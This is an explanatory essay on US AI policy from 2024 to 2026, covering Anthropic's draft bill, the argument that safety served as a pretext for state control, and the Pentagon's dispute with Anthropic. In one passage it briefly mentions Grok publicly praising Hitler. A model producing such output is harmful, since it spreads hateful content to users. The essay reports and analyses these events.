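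Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Government lawyers would surely raise that harm, but the law would require judges to consider only the harm an order would do.

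The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it might make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could not set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

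An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposal's contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had also objected to a provision in a separate Senate bill that would give the department an ongoing power to block models, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

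Anthropic had a commercial interest in making models hard to block, but it had also recently faced a hostile government. A federal judge had stopped the Pentagon from treating the company as a security risk, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic's procedure offers more protection against state control, since an independent judge would see the evidence before the government could act. The FRONTIER Act's procedure is better suited to a fast-moving disaster. A compromise could let the secretary act at once but require a judge to review the evidence within days.

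Neither bill would necessarily have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because officials might have struggled to show that it threatened 50 people or $1 billion in property.

Neither bill requires a license to release a model. In 2023, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Their 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. It would also have required the department to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization.

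### Does reporting lead to licensing?

Opponents of modest rules often warned that they would lead to stricter ones. In a 2003 article on slippery slopes, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh described a mechanism that fits AI well, in which a first law makes a second one cheaper to enforce. Once a government has registered every gun, for example, confiscating them is cheaper because officials know where they are.

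A reporting law for AI can make stricter regulation easier to introduce later. It identifies the developers, defines which models count and gives an agency trained staff. The reports may also reveal dangers that persuade legislators to go further. Companies that already pay to comply may support a licensing requirement that keeps out new competitors.

Evidence supports part of the critics' prediction that regulation would grow stricter. The four senators took their threshold from Biden's reporting order. *Model Legislation* (2024) shows that the Center for AI Policy, which wanted permits, also supported the federal reporting rule and asked Congress to authorize it. State laws then grew stricter. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, California and New York required developers to publish safety plans, Illinois added independent audits, and the first draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill built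 on the Illinois audits. The later version added licenses for the auditors.

But rules also became weaker or disappeared. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order after less than fifteen months, California replaced SB 1047 with a milder law, and New York removed the release ban from its bill. The Center for AI Policy also reduced its demands, and by July 2024 it was seeking agreement on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). The idea of licensing did not depend on reporting, since Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency five months before Biden signed his order.

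The stricter proposals of 2026 may owe more to events than to the earlier laws. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House, which had spent months dismissing such risks, then ordered a voluntary testing program led by the National Security Agency, with no reporting law to build on.

A reporting duty probably makes licensing somewhat more likely, mainly by making it easier to administer. The effect has been too weak to produce a federal license for AI models, even after several alarming incidents. Legislators can weaken it further by how they write a law. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let officials raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies it covers, but not lower them, so only Congress could extend it to smaller developers.

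## The argument that safety is a pretext for state control

Some opponents of AI rules believed that officials wanted far more power than any bill gave them. They argued that officials were using safety as a pretext for control over AI that the stated risks did not justify. The best-known evidence for this argument is Marc Andreessen's account, in a December 2024 interview, of private meetings in Washington that May.

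### Andreessen's account of the meetings

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, his partner at a16z, had met White House officials in Washington to raise their concerns about AI policy. Andreessen described the meetings to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials told them not to fund AI startups, which were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship, later quoted those words. Andreessen said officials also told them that two or three large companies would work with the government inside what he paraphrased as a "government cocoon", which would protect the companies from competition and let officials direct them.

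He also said he had asked how anyone could restrict AI when universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind it. Officials allegedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics.

Andreessen divided the motives for such control into safety, military relevance and social control. Social control alarmed him most, and he warned Weiss of a social credit system like China's, according to UnHerd. The division matters because an official who sincerely fears an accident, or wants to keep a weapon from China, is not using safety as a pretext for something else.

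Andreessen was a committed Trump supporter when he told this story, and had given at least $4.5 million to groups that backed Trump's campaign. The Free Press disclosed that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication. These ties don't make his account false, but they are reasons to compare it with other evidence.

### How the account varied

Andreessen had already told part of the story in July 2024 in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast in which he and Horowitz explained their choice of candidate. He told it again in January 2025 to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. Horowitz gave his own version to AWG a year later in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026).

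| Date | Speaker | What officials said about startups | What officials said about mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Both | Startups won't be important, and only a few companies will be able to build big models | "We will classify any area of math" that seems to lead in a bad direction |
| December 2024 | Andreessen | Don't fund them, because they won't be allowed to exist | We classified areas of physics and could do the same to mathematics |
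| January 2025 | Andreessen | "There will be no start-ups" | We will do it "if we need to" |
| February 2026 | Horowitz | Not discussed | "Yes, we can do that" |

All four versions include a comparison with nuclear secrecy, so an official probably did make one. They differ on how much of a threat it was. In July, according to Fortune (2024), Andreessen called the remark about mathematics "verbatim" and quoted a promise to act. In Horowitz's version, he raised the subject himself by arguing that regulating models means outlawing some mathematics. One official answered that the government could do that and had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. That answer is alarming, but it was a reply to a provocative question about what the government is able to do, and it does not show that anyone had a plan to do it.

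The remarks about startups changed even more. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a 2026 opinion article, quotes Horowitz complaining in the July podcast that White House officials "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to build big models. This was a forecast that many people in the industry shared, because training costs were rising so fast. In the account given by December, the officials were forbidding startups to exist.

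The change has at least two possible explanations. Andreessen may have held back in July and said more once the election was over. Or the account may have changed over several retellings, from a forecast about which companies could afford to compete to a decision about which companies the government would allow. The July podcast is the earliest version, so it is probably the least affected by retelling. But it was also a campaign endorsement, and in it Andreessen was already warning of an "OPEC of AI".

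Andreessen's explanation of his politics changed too. In July he called the proposed tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw". In December and January he presented the threat to AI as the reason he and Horowitz had turned to politics. He may have had both reasons, but he gave the AI meetings a larger part in the later accounts.

### Who attended, and how they replied

The official who made the nuclear comparison is anonymous in all four versions. In the July podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen said they had met White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They did not say which of the three, if any, had made the remarks. Andreessen told Douthat only that the people were "very senior" and belonged to the "inner core".

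In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein played a recording of Andreessen's account and asked Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, whether he had taken part in that conversation. Buchanan said "I met with him once" and remembered that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He did not say whether this was the meeting Andreessen had described, and he neither confirmed nor denied the quotations.

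He pointed instead to the long section on competition in Biden's executive order and to a memo telling agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors. Buchanan accepted that the rising cost of training pushed the industry toward big companies, but said the administration had tried to resist this. His account fits the view Horowitz described in July, except that Horowitz thought officials were content with the result.

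Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three inside the cocoon, rejected the account within weeks. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing", he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had met with officials and other AI companies, and said nobody had ever proposed such an arrangement. He doubted the administration was competent enough to carry one out.

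Altman had good reason to deny that the government was planning a cartel for his benefit, and no one has said he was at Andreessen's meeting. His denial is still useful evidence, because a plan to protect two or three companies would have been hard to carry out without telling them. But it doesn't rule out that one official speculated about such a plan in front of two investors.

Klein suggested a more ordinary explanation. He had heard people in the safety community argue that once frontier models became powerful enough, the government would have to control them and could not let their weights circulate freely, though he had not heard this from the Biden administration. An official who held this view could have said something close to what Andreessen remembered and meant it as a safety policy.

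### The argument in four premises

The pretext argument is stronger than one disputed conversation. It runs as follows:

1. Officials sought power over who builds AI and what it says.
2. The risks they cited do not justify that power.
3. A desire for control is the best explanation of the gap.
4. The same people had used similar power in this way before.

People who make the argument may reach any of three conclusions:

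- Intention: officials wanted control from the start and used safety as cover.
- Effect: officials may have been sincere, but their rules would have given them control anyway.
- Later abuse: neither the officials nor their rules were sinister, but a future government could use the same powers for its own ends.

Only the claim about intention implies that anyone lied, and it depends on all four premises. The claim about effect requires evidence of what the rules would do, but not of motive. The warning about later abuse requires the least, because it would hold even if every official in 2024 was honest. Critics often gave evidence for one of these claims but concluded another. For example, an official's remark about secrecy may show that a power exists without showing why anyone wants it.

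### Did officials seek such power?

Andreessen's account is the main evidence that officials wanted to decide who could build AI, but their public record suggests they did not. Biden's order told agencies to address the risks of concentrated control over the resources AI depends on. In January 2024, the government began a pilot program to give academic researchers free access to computing power.

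The strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that a ban was settled policy is the Department of Commerce's study of open-weight models, which Biden's order had requested. If officials had already decided that "those days are over" for people who release code on the internet, as Andreessen told Douthat, they could have used the study to propose limits. Buchanan said the resulting report, published in July 2024, about two months after the meetings, found that there was not yet evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

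A defender of Andreessen can reply that he was describing plans for a second term, as he told Douthat. An administration facing an election would have had reason to wait, and nobody can check what it would have done in 2025.

There is better evidence that officials wanted influence over what AI says. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 included research on avoiding harmful bias. Biden's order also asked for recommendations on how agencies should test the generative AI they used for "misleading" and "inflammatory" output. Deciding what fits those terms means judging speech, even if the tests applied only to the government's own tools. Andreessen went much further. He told Douthat that officials wanted complete political control of AI so that it would produce no hate speech or misinformation, but the order gave no one that power over models sold to the public.

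### Is control the best explanation?

Whether the second premise holds depends on which power the critic has in mind. The reporting duty in Biden's order was a light burden. Buchanan said that the leading companies had not known it was coming, and that some chief executives estimated it took one employee one day. A modest risk could justify a burden that small. Nothing known about AI in 2024 would have justified a cartel of three companies or a ban on publishing mathematics, but no published proposal from the administration contained either. The gap between the risk and the power sought is therefore large only if Andreessen's account is right.

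Even where officials did ask for too much, a desire for control is only one possible explanation. They may have overestimated the danger. They may have believed, as Horowitz reported, that only giant companies would matter, and so seen little harm in rules that suited those companies. Altman attributed the policy to incompetence. In July 2024 Andreessen himself was undecided, asking whether it came from "ignorance" or "malevolence".

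The military motive is the most neglected explanation. Buchanan told Klein that AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Department of Defense had not largely funded. As a result, the government understood AI less well than it had nuclear weapons or radar, and was less able to shape it. An official with this history in mind might well compare AI to nuclear technology when two investors asked about secrecy. Buchanan did want the government to have more influence over AI, but he said so on a popular podcast, which suggests he was not hiding that motive.

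Andreessen's view of politics inclines him toward the sinister explanation. He told Weiss that he had rebuilt his worldview with the help of James Burnham, a 20th-century writer who argued that expert managers come to run modern societies. Burnham also popularized the "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that a small organized group rules every society, whatever its constitution. When Weiss asked Andreessen whether he was a turncoat or had joined a new oligarchy against the old one, he answered "Both". If the iron law is true, official talk of the public interest will usually look like cover for a ruling group. But because the law would apply to every government, it can't be used to show that there was hidden control in the AI policy of 2024 in particular.

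Andreessen blamed censorship on the AI companies' own employees and said their companies were "born woke". If so, officials who wanted progressive chatbots didn't need to seize control of the companies, which were already producing them. He could answer that startups with other politics might have competed, and that a protected cartel would have stopped them. His whole argument then depends on the alleged ban on startups, which is the least well supported part of his story.

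### Nuclear secrecy

The official who compared AI with nuclear physics was roughly right about the history. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material they use. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In ordinary classification, by contrast, an official decides to make the government's own information secret.

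In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for months, until newspapers printed similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the state to make a private person's ideas secret.

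Andreessen's claim that whole fields of physics vanished is an exaggeration. Research on controlled fusion was secret for most of the 1950s, but the United States declassified it in 1958 and the field has been open and international since. Universities taught nuclear physics throughout. Horowitz told AWG that physics had made startlingly little progress since the era of Einstein and von Neumann, and wondered whether secrecy had hidden something important, though he admitted he did not know what. During those decades, physicists working in the open developed the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and has passed nearly every test.

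Horowitz also argued that secrecy had failed because the Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design anyway. Soviet spies did steal the design, but Soviet scientists still needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, and secrecy may have delayed countries with fewer spies.

The precedent also shows how hard it would be to do the same to AI. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover mathematics or software, and presidents can normally classify only information that the government owns or controls. Classification rules exclude basic research with no clear connection to national security. A 1951 law lets the government keep some patent applications secret, but it does not cover textbooks or papers already online. Officials would have needed a new act of Congress to classify the mathematics of AI, and it would have had to cover linear algebra that millions of students already know.

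The nuclear precedent supports the warning that safety powers could later be abused, because Congress once gave officials sweeping power over ideas and part of that power remains in force after 80 years. The precedent offers little support for the claim that safety is a pretext for control. The danger from nuclear weapons was real, and few historians think the government invented it to control physicists.

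### The encryption fights of the 1990s

Encryption is the closer precedent, because the government tried to restrict mathematics that ordinary people used. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a license to export it, and officials usually allowed only versions with keys short enough for an intelligence agency to break. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, and closed the case in 1996 without charges.

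In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With legal authorization, investigators could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. The administration presented the chip as voluntary and said it would help people protect their privacy without helping criminals and terrorists.

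Privacy campaigners predicted, with reason, that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained documents showing that the FBI and other agencies had concluded two years earlier that such a scheme would work only if the law required it. Criminals could otherwise buy a different product. The documents are evidence that what officials said in public differed from what they thought necessary in private. Andreessen's account lacks evidence of this kind.

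Yet the gap concerned how far officials would go. Their stated purpose, keeping wiretaps working, seems to have been their real one. Opponents of the Clipper chip argued that stored keys would be a target for thieves, that a future government could misuse them, and that criminals would avoid the system. None of these arguments required proof of a hidden motive. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. The scheme soon collapsed, and by 2000 the government had dropped most limits on exporting encryption.

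The encryption fights also involved one person who literally fits the claim about the "same people", Joe Biden. In 1991, as a senator, he introduced a crime bill with a clause urging communications companies to make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed. Zimmermann said the clause prompted the release of PGP. A single non-binding clause from 32 years before his AI order is weak evidence of a habit, but Biden was on the side of government access.

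### Pressure on social media companies

Andreessen relied most on recent precedents, which are stronger because they involve the same administration. In one, two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. A federal appeals court found that the White House and several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing the platforms or becoming too closely involved in their decisions.

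The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* on June 26, 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was the likely cause of the restrictions on their posts. Platforms had started to restrict some of this content before the officials contacted them. The court did not decide whether the pressure was legal. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

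Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company for months to remove content about COVID-19, including humor and satire. Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong but wrote that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. The letter is good evidence for the fourth premise because it confirms that officials tried to influence lawful speech in the name of public health.

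In his *Murthy* dissent, Alito stressed that platforms depend on the government's goodwill because officials can threaten them with antitrust suits or the loss of legal protections. An AI company that needed a license for every model would depend on it much more. An official could then influence a chatbot's answers without writing any rule about speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided four weeks before *Murthy*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their power over companies to punish views they dislike. But a company has to be willing to sue, and one waiting for a license may prefer to cooperate.

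The other recent precedent is cryptocurrency. Andreessen told Douthat that the administration had tried to kill the industry through lawsuits and by getting banks to close the accounts of founders and their families. He expected AI to be next. Letters that the exchange Coinbase obtained through a lawsuit support part of this account. They show that a federal bank regulator had asked banks to pause new cryptocurrency business, but not that it ordered them to close founders' personal accounts. The large exchange FTX had just collapsed through fraud, so the regulator had grounds for concern about risk. But it used private letters when a public rule would have let companies object, and that is a fair reason to distrust informal power.

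### The House report and the Republican platform

In December 2024, a week after Andreessen's interview, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, an interim report that made the pretext argument about AI at length. It accused Biden administration officials of pressing AI companies to reduce "bias" and misinformation, which the committee regarded as a demand for censorship. It also alleged that federal agencies had paid for AI tools that could find and suppress disfavored posts, and that officials had worked with foreign governments whose AI rules would limit what Americans could say.

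The committee's best evidence concerned the grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, had supported several university projects to help platforms deal with misinformation. In an earlier report, the committee had published a pitch from one of these projects, in which researchers at the University of Michigan offered to take over "the difficult responsibility of censorship" from platforms. The foundation replied that it did not censor anyone and had no role in platforms' content policies. Congress had asked for some of this work, in a law on manipulated media that Trump signed in December 2020.

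These grants were mostly about social media. The report was much less convincing on whether the government had changed any chatbot's output. A request to reduce bias can mean favoring one party, but it can also mean keeping a hiring tool from rejecting qualified women. The committee tended to treat both as censorship. It also said little about the dangers that most concerned safety advocates, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent. Testing for that danger is not censorship, even though another agency funded a tool to flag false posts.

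The committee recommended that government stay out of private decisions about misinformation and bias in AI, stop funding research on censorship, and avoid regulation that would give officials leverage over developers. The last recommendation is based on the risk that officials could later abuse that leverage, so accepting it does not require believing in a plot. It is the soundest part of the report, but it would rule out useful rules along with dangerous ones unless Congress considered how much leverage each rule creates.

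The Republican platform of July 2024 had expressed the same idea, accusing Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" and promising AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Horowitz and Andreessen read the passage aloud in their July podcast and said they had confirmed it with Trump over dinner. Techdirt claims the dinner led Trump to rewrite part of the platform, but the podcast passages it quotes show only that they discussed it with him.

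The accusation has some basis, since parts of Biden's order dealt with discrimination and equity, which many conservatives see as left-wing projects. These parts mostly told agencies how to apply existing civil rights law in areas such as housing, benefits and criminal justice. The reporting duty for frontier models was separate. Trump repealed the whole order, which removed the safety provisions along with the ones the platform had called radical.

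### The order against "woke AI"

Trump then used federal power to influence what chatbots say. His order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for language models that agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the model's removal.

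The first premise of the pretext argument fits this order better than it fits Biden's, because the new order is explicitly about the content of AI output. To keep its government contract, a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might change it for everyone.

On the second premise, the order's stated reason is partly sound. An agency that uses a chatbot for research needs accurate answers, and the order cites errors like those Google's Gemini had made with historical figures. But all its examples concern progressive bias. An administration worried only about reliability would probably also have mentioned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had praised Hitler in public posts two weeks before Trump signed the order.

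The third premise doesn't fit well, because there is little concealment to explain. The order's title names its political target. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a government may generally choose what it buys. Companies can comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, which gives users more information and need not change any answers. Guidance from the White House budget office that December relied heavily on disclosures of this kind. However, this mild enforcement policy could change without a new law, and the order lets officials decide what counts as an ideological judgment.

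As for the fourth premise, by July 2025 the administration had used federal money and access to punish people it disagreed with. It had frozen Harvard's research funds and restricted law firms that had represented its opponents. Federal judges had struck down its orders against four of the firms.

Anyone who thinks that Biden's record on social media proved a plan to control AI should therefore find this order at least as worrying. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, made the same complaint that Republicans had made a year earlier and urged AI companies to resist government pressure over their speech. People who dismissed that complaint in 2024 but made it themselves in 2025 were also inconsistent. Both cases suggest that officials of either party are tempted to treat their own idea of neutral speech as a technical standard.

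### The argument returns in 2026

The pretext argument came back in March 2026, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, reposted the recording of Andreessen's interview with Weiss and said the Biden officials behind that agenda now worked for Anthropic. Dan Schneider, vice president of MRC Free Speech America, said the account explained why the Biden administration had given grants for algorithms that suppressed right-leaning media. Together, these claims combined Andreessen's story and the House committee's evidence into a single alleged plan, now based at Anthropic.

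Anthropic did hire Biden officials. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, names Tarun Chhabra, a former National Security Council official who leads the company's national security policy. It also lists people with Republican backgrounds, including Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, whom Anthropic brought in that February. Former officials of both parties often take such jobs. Neither Sacks's post nor Andreessen's account identifies Chhabra or any other Anthropic employee as the person who talked about startups or mathematics.

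Sacks was citing a story about the danger of government control while defending the government's freedom to use AI as it wished. At the same time, Anthropic was trying to stop the government from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, among other things. A company that wanted to help the state control people would have had little reason to oppose such uses.

A few months later, after the Trump administration had restricted the release of several frontier models, Techdirt argued that this was a "much dumber and much worse version" of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning. Its writer found no public objection from either man. Techdirt concluded that their fear of state control had also been a pretext, and that they really wanted access to the president. It cited the investor Jason Calacanis, who answered "Because Biden didn't return their calls" when asked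 why Silicon Valley had been so angry with Biden.

Their silence counts against them. According to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen had also joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which made him an adviser to the government that imposed the restrictions. But Techdirt's conclusion about their motives has the same weakness as Andreessen's conclusion about Biden's. Calacanis does not work for a16z and was explaining how business people think in general. Investors may keep quiet because they trust this administration more, because they fear it, or because AI has become more dangerous since 2024.

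Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy, strongly criticized the new restrictions, complaining that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. But according to Techdirt, he thought the government had changed direction because the models had become capable enough to frighten the people in charge, not because of an authoritarian plan.

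## Government control on national security grounds

The Trump administration defended its 2026 restrictions on AI on national security grounds, mainly the need for protection from rival states. People were already making this argument for state control in 2024, and some of them expected government to take a far larger role than any safety bill proposed.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known argument for government control on national security grounds is "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, until the company dismissed him that spring.

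Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of copies, which would speed up research until AI far surpassed people. A country with such AI would have a decisive military advantage, so China would try hard to build or steal it. Spies could take a finished model's weights or the unpublished methods behind it. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essays, he thought the methods could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold advantage in computing power. He compared the companies' security to that of an ordinary startup.

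Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that private companies could not manage superintelligence alone. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will be "at the helm" and the leading companies will have merged "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his).

Readers disagree about whether to call the plan nationalization. The notes compare it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed, not to literal nationalization. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls it the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history, and points out that Aschenbrenner says he would "almost never" support heavy government involvement in industry. The companies might keep their shareholders, but a government that decides what they build and who may use it has most of an owner's power.

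Aschenbrenner responded to fears of tyranny by arguing that American checks and balances had survived more than 200 years of new technology. He also thought it would be worse to leave such power with a few chief executives. But checks and balances work poorly on secret projects. Only a handful of members of Congress knew what the original Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

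In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as an example of growing calls for government involvement, and asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has been about half right so far. Security agencies became involved after a jump in what AI could do, roughly when he expected. But the government has dealt with AI companies one at a time rather than merging any of them, and it has declared one a security risk.

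### Biden's national security memorandum

Biden's security policy was much more modest. On October 24, 2024, he issued the first *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which his executive order had called for a year earlier. In it, he directed agencies to use AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety. FedScoop reported that he also directed the AI Safety Institute to seek, within 180 days, voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

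According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition is more flexible than the executive order's computing threshold, but it leaves more to officials' judgment.

The memorandum gave agencies instructions and put no duties on developers. An accompanying 2024 framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and from removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the government punished a company that insisted on setting its own limits on surveillance and weapons.

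Divyansh Kaushik, a security consultant, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security". The breadth matters because courts defer to the government more on security than on most other subjects, and officials can keep more of their evidence secret.

### Why security was easier to accept

Many accelerationists who rejected safety rules did not object to this kind of policy. Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. In his Paris speech, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" but also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* called Biden's memorandum a comprehensive strategy for harnessing AI. The same free-market group had published Adam Thierer's warning that fear of catastrophe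 leads to global control.

In a safety argument, the danger is the developer's own product, whereas in a security argument it is usually a foreign enemy. Safety policy in 2024 meant tests, audits and liability for companies, while security policy meant defense contracts, protection from spies and limits on what China could buy. A country in a race with China also has a reason to build faster. The venture capital firm a16z had a financial interest in security policy too, since it had invested heavily in defense startups.

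There is also a principled reason. Most libertarians accept that defending the country is the government's job, but many don't think it is the government's job to judge whether a chatbot is safe.

But a security justification doesn't limit the state's power any better than a safety justification does. Officials can decide that an American company is a threat, and a law written for foreign saboteurs may then apply to it.

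### What the administration did in 2026

Trump's officials used several different powers over AI companies in 2026, and Congress had not written any of them for frontier models.

| Action | Legal basis | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| February 27: all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | A directive that Trump posted on social media | A federal judge blocked it |
| March 3: Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" to national security systems | Section 3252, from a 2010 defense procurement law | The same judge set it aside on August 27 |
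| March 3: the Pentagon excludes Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court upheld it on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| June 2: government review of new models before release | An executive order that relies on companies' consent | In force; the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September 10 |
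| June 12: foreigners may not use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license | Export control law | The Commerce Department ended it on June 30 |

The administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the dispute that followed. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

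Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a safety concern when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also raised a concern about social control, arguing that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Biden had used the same act to require safety reports, and conservatives had objected that he was stretching it. Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

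Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

### The government's reasons

Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses takes part of that decision for itself. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government but would not sell Claude for those two uses.

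Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued in a four-page memo that the company was a security risk. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. Michael later said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

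Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

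Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the Pentagon without claiming that judges should stay out of the dispute. Thayer (2026) agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

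These are good reasons to buy from someone else but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a threat to national security, and they don't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's actions on March 26. Lin wrote that if the chain of command were the real concern, the Pentagon could "just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

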